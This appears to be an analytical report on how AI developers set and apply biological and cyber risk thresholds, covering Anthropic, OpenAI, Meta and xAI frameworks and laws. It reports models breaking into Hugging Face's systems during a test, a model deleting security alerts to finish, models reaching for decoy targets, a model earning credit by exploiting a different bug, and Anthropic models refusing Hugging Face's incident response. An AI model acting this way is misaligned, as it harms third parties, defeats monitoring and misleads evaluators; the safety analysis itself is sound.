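Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 came closer to requiring proof. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the complete compromise of a well-protected company network, and worked out scenarios in which an attacker might cause them. It rated a model "critical" if the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk, in which case it had to stop development. It rated a model "high" if the model gave significant help without making the whole scenario possible, and would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk.

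A uniqueness test prevents false alarms over help that attackers can already get elsewhere. But the result depends on what counts as available. If two companies release equally capable models and each counts the other's as an existing tool, neither model is unique, so neither company has to act.

Other frameworks avoid this by using a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's first policy excluded other companies' language models from the comparison entirely, to avoid a "race to the bottom". But as a fixed baseline ages, it becomes a worse guide to how much harm one company could prevent by restricting its model.

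xAI relied on benchmark scores instead. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made release conditional on a model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone with the questions can check such a rule, and there is little room to argue about the result. But the score measures whether the safeguards work, not how dangerous the model would be without them. A model that knows nothing about weapons and an expert model that nearly always refuses would both pass.

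The limit also offers weak protection against a determined attacker. If a model answers one question in 20 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer is dangerous depends on the model's ability, which the score does not measure.

### What the law adds

The EU code, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under that chapter, developers define tiers of risk, decide in advance what they will accept, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with that margin included. The margin must allow for improvements after testing, poor elicitation and safeguards that fail.

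A developer could build a margin from those parts, though the code gives no formula. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80 on some test. Past tests have underestimated similar models by up to 10 points, and a model could gain another 5 before the next assessment. The developer should then act at 65. Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed because nobody could estimate such quantities with confidence. Developers following the code would still face that difficulty, and they must explain how they dealt with it.

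California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to developers. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law does not prescribe the thresholds, the tests or a safety margin, and it does not require developers to treat an unclear result as dangerous. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

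The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties, so a company that prepared only for harm on that scale could overlook smaller disasters that the law covers.

Companies have responded to legal requirements with documents separate from their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the baseline requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

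Making developers keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. If a developer promises to treat a model as dangerous unless it can show that the model isn't, a regulator can ask for the evidence and check whether the developer acted accordingly. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to use its judgement.

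## Biological weapons ratings since Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards only to Opus 4. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not concluded that Opus 4 needed the safeguards but could not rule it out, which was sufficient reason under its policy to apply them.

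### What the tests of Opus 4 showed

Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked with versions of the models that had no safeguards. Anthropic published these results in the system card for the two models:

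| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | 1 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was in the acceptable range, but the margin of error was too wide to rely on that result. If the internet group's true average was 18%, the uplift would be 3.5 times for Opus 4 and 2.3 times for Sonnet 4, so clearing Opus 4 would have been a mistake, but clearing Sonnet 4 would not.

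Anthropic based the decision partly on the test results. But after releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and wanted to start finding their faults.

The main new safeguard was a set of filters that checked users' requests and the model's answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons. They were meant to block long, detailed help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

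Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a virus like the one behind COVID with Claude Opus 4's help. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic had not kept a 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, though it did not object to the caution itself. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later pointed out that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised.

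Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4. Outsiders could read the threshold but had no preset test to check the claim against. The only penalty for breaking the policy was damage to the company's reputation.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use software by itself. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this. It had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach the High level.

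A fast filter checked conversations for biology topics, and a second model judged whatever the filter flagged. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that got past the safeguards on all ten of its test questions.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework did not require the precaution. OpenAI gave its next main model, GPT-5, the same treatment in August.

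### Trials that could have settled the question

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model turned out not to need them. Trials with human participants were the most direct way to test whether it needed them. The table includes three trials that compared people using AI models with people who had only the internet.

| Trial | Participants and task | Result with AI models |
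|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 153 novices, eight weeks of hands-on work | 5.2% finished the whole workflow, against 6.6% without AI |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices, eight sets of tasks on a computer | 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
| The protocol trial that CSIS describes | Non-experts, a written protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |

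The laboratory trial came closest to testing the presumption about Opus 4, because its participants used models of the same generation. Only nine people finished the whole workflow, so the researchers also looked at its five tasks separately. The AI group did better on four, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

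Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. Even the middle estimate is hard to interpret, because a modest gain on each task could compound into a larger one. If the success rate rose by a factor of 1.4 on each of three consecutive steps, it would rise by a factor of 2.7 over all three.

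In the computer-based trial, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. More practised users might get more help than these trials measured.

The trials found large gains in planning but small or no gains in laboratory work. Making a weapon takes both, so people could disagree about whether the models were dangerous, depending on whether they thought the main obstacle was knowledge or laboratory skill.

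Anthropic ran two more trials on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, people writing protocols with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of about one error may be due to chance. The drop to 4.3 is larger, but it compares Mythos Preview only with other models, so it doesn't show how much the model adds to internet access.

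By then Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 several times. It never announced that the safeguards had been unnecessary, and it applied the same presumption to later models.

### CB-1: presumed for known weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones.

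Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In September it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way, partly because that model was more capable than earlier ones it had conservatively treated as CB-1. The table gives both models' scores on the automated tests for the CB-1 threshold.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mark for notable ability |
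|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First long virology task | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.221 (expert average) |
| Evading checks on DNA orders, targets passed | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These scores had little influence on the rating. Mythos 5 fell below the mark on the first virology task, but Anthropic found that the model had written shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn points, so Anthropic did not treat the lower score as a sign of lower ability. Passing the mark was not decisive either, because Mythos Preview had already done so on both tasks. Such tests can still reveal a sudden jump, but models already score around 0.9, which leaves little room for one on the scale.

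Small differences on the image-based test don't mean much either. When Anthropic updated the test's software to suit newer models, the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reversed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. All four scores are far above the experts' 0.221.

Anthropic plans to retire the test of DNA orders because it is a poor proxy. The test measures whether a model can design DNA that would assemble into a virus while evading screening by companies that make DNA to order. Its automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not, so neither a low score nor a high one is strong evidence of how dangerous a model is.

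The test's threshold for high concern also rose between the June and September system cards. In June, a model met it by evading every screening method for at least one target. In September, it had to evade every method for all ten targets. This may only be a correction, since the June wording let a model meet the threshold for high concern without meeting the one for low concern. But an evaluator comparing the two cards could conclude that a model was safer when only the threshold had risen.

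Anthropic is inconsistent about whether its CB-1 rating is a belief about the model or a precaution. The September card's summary says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", while the detailed section says only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the tests and trials justify using the safeguards but do not establish that a person with basic training could make a weapon with the model's help.

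Presuming that a model is dangerous protects people only where the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users, which probably reduced the danger. But during that time, Anthropic was citing its safeguards as a reason to consider the risk low.

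### CB-2: judged not crossed, with extra safeguards

In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It also thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

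The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise in which teams planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

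If every ranking of the six teams was equally likely, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so chance could easily explain why they came out ahead. The result is better evidence that specialists had no large advantage. But because every team used the model, the exercise could not show whether the model had closed a gap between generalists and specialists or the task never needed a specialist. A pair of teams without the model would have helped to answer that.

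Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, a 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides insights few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

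Anthropic based its verdict mainly on Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. The model rarely came up with new ideas and tended to accept weak plans instead of challenging them. It also made mistakes that only an expert would catch, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to question it could correct these errors, but others carried them into their later work.

Those mistakes should hinder a novice more than an expert, so they are also evidence that the model has not crossed CB-1. Anthropic uses them to conclude that the model has not crossed CB-2 but still presumes that it has crossed CB-1. Both choices can be reasonable if the CB-1 rating is a precaution. If Anthropic means it as a finding, the company needs to explain how a novice would get past errors that it thinks would defeat a well-funded team.

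The May 2026 change in the threshold's wording also affected the June verdict. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems to meet the 2025 threshold, which covered substantially speeding up a state's weapons programme, but under the new wording a model had to replace scarce experts.

Anthropic restricted advanced biology research on Fable 5 despite the verdict. It kept these restrictions, which were wider than those on weaker models such as Opus 5, for the next version of the model. Fable 5's filters still barred work such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic loosened them in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

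The people these restrictions are meant to stop may have scientific training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. This is evidence that skilled people may try to misuse the models, but much weaker evidence that the models gave them help they could not get elsewhere.

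### The November rating of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic again decided in November that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. The system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes exercises in which 16 participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

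Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility so far, and the best plan overall came from a team of experts on these viruses. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Work could be faster and plans still score poorly if the model speeds up reading and analysis but doesn't remove the step that would make a plan fail.

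The 15 days are not comparable with the 40 to 95 days from June because the tasks were different. The participants' opinions also don't replace a comparison group, because after two days of relying on a model, people may find it hard to judge what they could have done without it.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a further gain on a protein-design test, from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 to 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5, from a cheaper line of models, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The cheaper line overtook Mythos 5.1, September's top model, on this skill within about two months, so a developer can't assume that a model is less dangerous because it is lower in the product range.

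Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2. He asked what kind of higher score would have changed the verdict, and doubted that Anthropic's method would catch the decisive improvement in advance.

### Why one missing step can decide a rating

The CB-2 threshold favours a finding of "not crossed", even if everyone acts in good faith, because it describes an end state. Evaluators need evidence about every part of the work for which a team would otherwise have needed a leading specialist before they can conclude that a model has crossed it, but one part where the model falls short or the evidence is unclear is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

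Suppose the work needs five kinds of expertise, and a model that has all five would demonstrate each one convincingly in 90% of assessments. If the results are independent, it would demonstrate all five only 59% of the time. Evaluators who required a convincing result on each before rating the model dangerous would wrongly clear it 41% of the time. If law or ethics prevented them from testing one of the five, they would clear it every time.

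Anthropic has a good answer to part of this argument. The CB-2 threshold assumes a well-resourced team that can do laboratory work, so Anthropic did not reject CB-2 just because a language model can't. Such a team would hire a leading specialist for originality and strategic judgement. Testers found weaknesses in both areas in several exercises and in successive models, and outside readers of the public evidence reached the same conclusion.

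But the argument does describe how Anthropic handled missing evidence. In June, Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work, and it listed this among the limitations that counted against CB-2. For CB-1, by contrast, Anthropic presumes that the model is dangerous when evidence is missing.

The list of disqualifying weaknesses also changed between models. The June card named poor ideas and poor strategic judgement, and separately noted that the model invented citations. The September model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found. Anthropic added this and poor technical calibration to the list. Both may be serious problems, but without a list fixed in advance, evaluators can always find a remaining weakness in an improved model and call it disqualifying.

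Anthropic acknowledges that better prompts and supporting software partly fix these weaknesses, but it found that poor ideas and gaps in knowledge persisted. A well-resourced team would presumably make these improvements, so the weaknesses that remain afterward should count for much more than those that careful users can avoid.

The bias in the verdict did less damage than it might have because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. The verdict mainly gave the company more freedom, since no rule required it to add the biology filters in June or specified what it had to show before loosening them in August.

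### Adding warning levels below the threshold

One remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as firm limits and add warning levels between them. Each level would cover one bottleneck and use evidence a developer can collect, such as how much time the model saves or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers each level and the safeguards that follow. Once a level was triggered, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so.

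Anthropic already sets marks for notable ability on its automated tests, but passing one has no fixed consequence. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 passed the mark set at the 75th percentile of human participants. Anthropic calls this kind of ability necessary but insufficient for the danger it worries about. With a warning level, passing could trigger a harder test or a restriction on one kind of work, without implying that the model had crossed CB-2.

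Anthropic's exercises show how hard it would be to choose the triggers. If the trigger were generalist teams beating specialist teams, Mythos 5 would have met it in June, but the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1 would not have met it in September. A trigger of ten working days saved would have separated Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5 in November, but nobody could have applied it to the June result without adjusting for the different task. Small panels and changing tasks would produce both false alarms and missed dangers.

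Developers could reduce these problems by using more teams, including some that work without the model, and by running the old and new tasks on the same model before switching. They could also make a level harder to leave than to reach, so that one chance result doesn't remove a safeguard. These changes wouldn't show how far a warning level is from a real weapon, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed partly because that information was missing. Warning levels would work better as reasons for specific precautions than as measurements of that distance.

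The early levels should also have mild consequences. If every improvement in literature review triggered a broad biology filter, the filter would block much useful research to prevent very little harm. The first level could require a larger trial, and the second could restrict the tasks where the model had removed a bottleneck.

Levels like these would probably have required roughly the filters that Anthropic chose to add for Mythos 5. The levels would have made more difference in August, when Anthropic would have had to identify the bottleneck behind each restriction and show that the new filters still protected it before allowing more biology work.

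## Cyberattack ratings and the case of OpenAI's Astra

Cyber ratings are easier to check than biology ratings, so evaluators have a fair chance of learning whether a cautious rating was right. OpenAI had that chance in 2026, about nine months after it began presuming that its next models might be dangerous.

### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, the lower of its two cyber thresholds. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At that pace, models would reach 100% within another three months, and the exercises would no longer distinguish between them.

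OpenAI had still rated the November model below High, so the new presumption was a forecast. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the change was in the models' ability to work for long periods, and that attacks relying on this were easier to defend against. "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily", he said.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out.

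OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. All of them had required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI tested each skill separately and set pass marks, which it called canary thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. Any High model would have to pass them, but OpenAI did not consider a pass proof that a model was High.

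The improvement was small on some tests. The new model only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, yet it scored 87% on the consistency test and the new model scored 90%. With three runs at each of 34 tasks, that is a difference of about three runs in 102. The gap was larger on the simulated networks, where the older model completed 8 of 15 at least once and the new one completed 12.

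Most importantly, the tests did not show that the model could beat a well-defended target. The simulated networks had little of the monitoring that might interrupt a real attack, and less clutter than a network in daily use. In one scenario that included detection, the model set off too many alerts and was stopped. It then found an unintended way to delete the alerts and finish. OpenAI closed that route and recorded a failure, although a real company could easily leave a similar route open.

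Irregular's outside tests gave less reason for concern. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the company's long scenarios. On the short tasks, it did no better in any category than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High. (The two models ran with different supporting software.)

Acting on such weak evidence was still reasonable because the precaution was mild. Logged-in users kept the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and only those who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced the first High cyber safeguards on a general-purpose model, which exposed far more people to any false alarms.

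OpenAI's public statements blurred the difference between a precaution and a finding. On the day OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced a much stronger precaution. Only selected technology and security companies would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which they would use to find and fix flaws in important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had limited a new model in this way before. Anthropic noted in the model's system card that the restriction did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

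Anthropic had much more evidence than OpenAI had in February. It reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned about the model's ability to also combine exploit primitives into complete attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided an outside check. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting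 off alerts, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equally capable, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

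Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. If they had searched nearly four times as hard with an older model, they might have found as many flaws.

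The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still thought the model's lower rate of false alarms could make a practical difference by reducing the time people spend checking its reports.

The review therefore supports the restriction because of the jump in the model's ability to build attacks, which is the reason Cheng and colleagues gave. The thousands of flaws are weaker evidence of a leap in ability, but they were a good reason to give defenders a head start. Anthropic released Fable 5, with strong safeguards, nine weeks after announcing the restriction. The value of the head start depends on how many flaws the partners fixed before attackers could use similar models.

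Anthropic could act quickly because it didn't have to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. But outsiders had no standard for judging when the company should lift the restriction, or whether it should apply the same restriction to its next model.

### When a test reaches someone else's systems

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while undergoing a cyber evaluation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

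The incident made full demonstrations look riskier. To find the most a model can do, evaluators give it difficult attacks to carry out and remove safeguards that might stop it. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they would also interfere with a capability test. The company later built a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation and placed decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried to reach them.

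The decision to run a test should account for the risk of an accident. In the earlier worked example, a second test saved about 31 units when B was 500. If that test also carried a 1% chance of a break-out causing 5,000 units of harm, it would add 50 units of harm on average, more than it saved, and would no longer be worth running. The risk is likely to be highest with the most capable models, which are the ones evaluators most need to test.

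Better isolation lowers the risk but has drawbacks. After the incident, OpenAI stopped its models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested Astra on a fully offline version of the evaluation. This version is safer but less realistic, because an attacker would normally have internet access.

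Anthropic's models also raised a false alarm when Hugging Face tried to use them in its response to the attack. The models refused to help, so Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model, Forlini reported.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed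 to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

On 18 August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model two days later.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage of an attack, was the weakest part of the case. OpenAI found that on one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it had been given, then got full credit by exploiting a different, publicly known bug that it recalled. The newer set of 20 V8 bugs reduced this problem.

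The expert-led tests were much closer to a demonstration. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once, and the experts supervised it without offering ideas or steering the search, whereas in XBOW's six-day campaign with Sol, people chose the targets and redirected the work.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. The experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the browser test after a day, and they would have overstated the success if they had stopped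 at 29 hours without checking the target.

Irregular's results support the Critical rating less clearly. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

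One way for a model to reach Critical is to build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's card describes successes against one browser and one operating system, so the company still had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, since both are among the better-defended kinds of software and Astra had little human help. It is also a much smaller inference than the one OpenAI made in February, when it had no success against a hardened target.

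Hardened software also differs from a network whose staff are watching for intruders, the situation Matin had in mind in December. Results on Irregular's short tasks suggest less progress in avoiding detection than in finding flaws and attacking networks. Astra's average success rate on the detection tasks was 52%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, although Irregular may not have used the same tasks both times. Astra scored 100% on the short tasks in the other two areas.

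### What 25 days of caution bought and cost

Astra was not public in August, so the precautions mainly protected against theft of the model and against its own actions inside OpenAI. The second danger was plausible. In a test with 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's internal systems, including tools that control what can reach the internet, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. OpenAI has further layers of defence behind such software. Still, if it had waited for proof, a model with this ability would have run under looser controls for another 25 days, and nobody can tell whether anything would have gone wrong.

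Starting early also saved time. OpenAI could release Astra on 3 September because much of the work on safeguards was finished. If the same work had begun on 1 September and taken 25 days longer to complete, the release would have slipped to 28 September. When a warning is correct, the developer would have had to do much of the early precautionary work anyway.

The downsides are harder to attribute because the Hugging Face incident had already slowed OpenAI down. The table separates the measures as far as the company's statements allow. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding it for doing well.

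| Measure | Prompted by | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Hold on a large training run | Both | Until 28 August |
| Pause in Astra work without the strictest security | 7 August rating | Many jobs still on hold on 18 August |
| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools | 7 August rating | Roughly 20% extra computing |
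| Later release | Both | A few weeks |
| Full cyber abilities for a small group only | Critical rating | From release |

The monitoring figure is OpenAI's estimate across everything it monitors, and the company says the figure varies a lot between jobs. OpenAI also wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no total. Without a total, outsiders can't calculate how likely the danger had to be to justify the August precautions.

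After the release, OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to those responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government, and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The next table shows how often the models completed two kinds of task that defenders use to check whether flaws are exploitable and to test their own systems.

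| Task | Sol, ordinary access | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A defender without special access could get almost none of this work done with Astra, but the same was true of Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. Most of the obstacles on these tasks came from restrictions that predated the Critical rating. With Astra, OpenAI added a second monitor, which looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. According to OpenAI, if this monitor pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

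### The ratings nobody has confirmed

Astra's rating was confirmed, but a single case is compatible with almost any rate of false alarms. A finding that Astra was below Critical wouldn't have counted against the policy either, because a developer that acts on a 10% chance of danger should expect about nine false alarms for each real one.

The case also reveals little about acting on weaker evidence. Before OpenAI's August announcement, Astra had done very well in internal tests and had worried the experts who assessed it. OpenAI had much less evidence when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

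OpenAI made both the August and the September judgements. After weeks of burdensome precautions, it had a reason to find that they had been necessary, but it also had a commercial reason to find that Astra needed fewer restrictions. The flaws are easier to check than these judgements, because OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI has not confirmed the High rating it gave GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In September, it still referred to the model as the first it had "treated as" High. OpenAI has since retired two of the three tests behind the rating because new models find them too easy. Later models are clearly more capable, but their results can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold.

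OpenAI's biology rating has gone unconfirmed for longer. The company first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and nearly 14 months later it was treating Astra the same way, still as a precaution. Astra passed three of the four tests for that level. It passed one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, and the pass mark is 80%. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests are now too easy and says further laboratory trials might change the rating, but elsewhere in the same card it states that Astra "reaches" High.

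An unconfirmed rating may still be correct. OpenAI could confirm the Critical rating within weeks by running the attacks on its own computers, but it has no comparable way to confirm a biology rating. The confirmation of Astra's rating is therefore no evidence that cyber ratings are more accurate than biology ratings.

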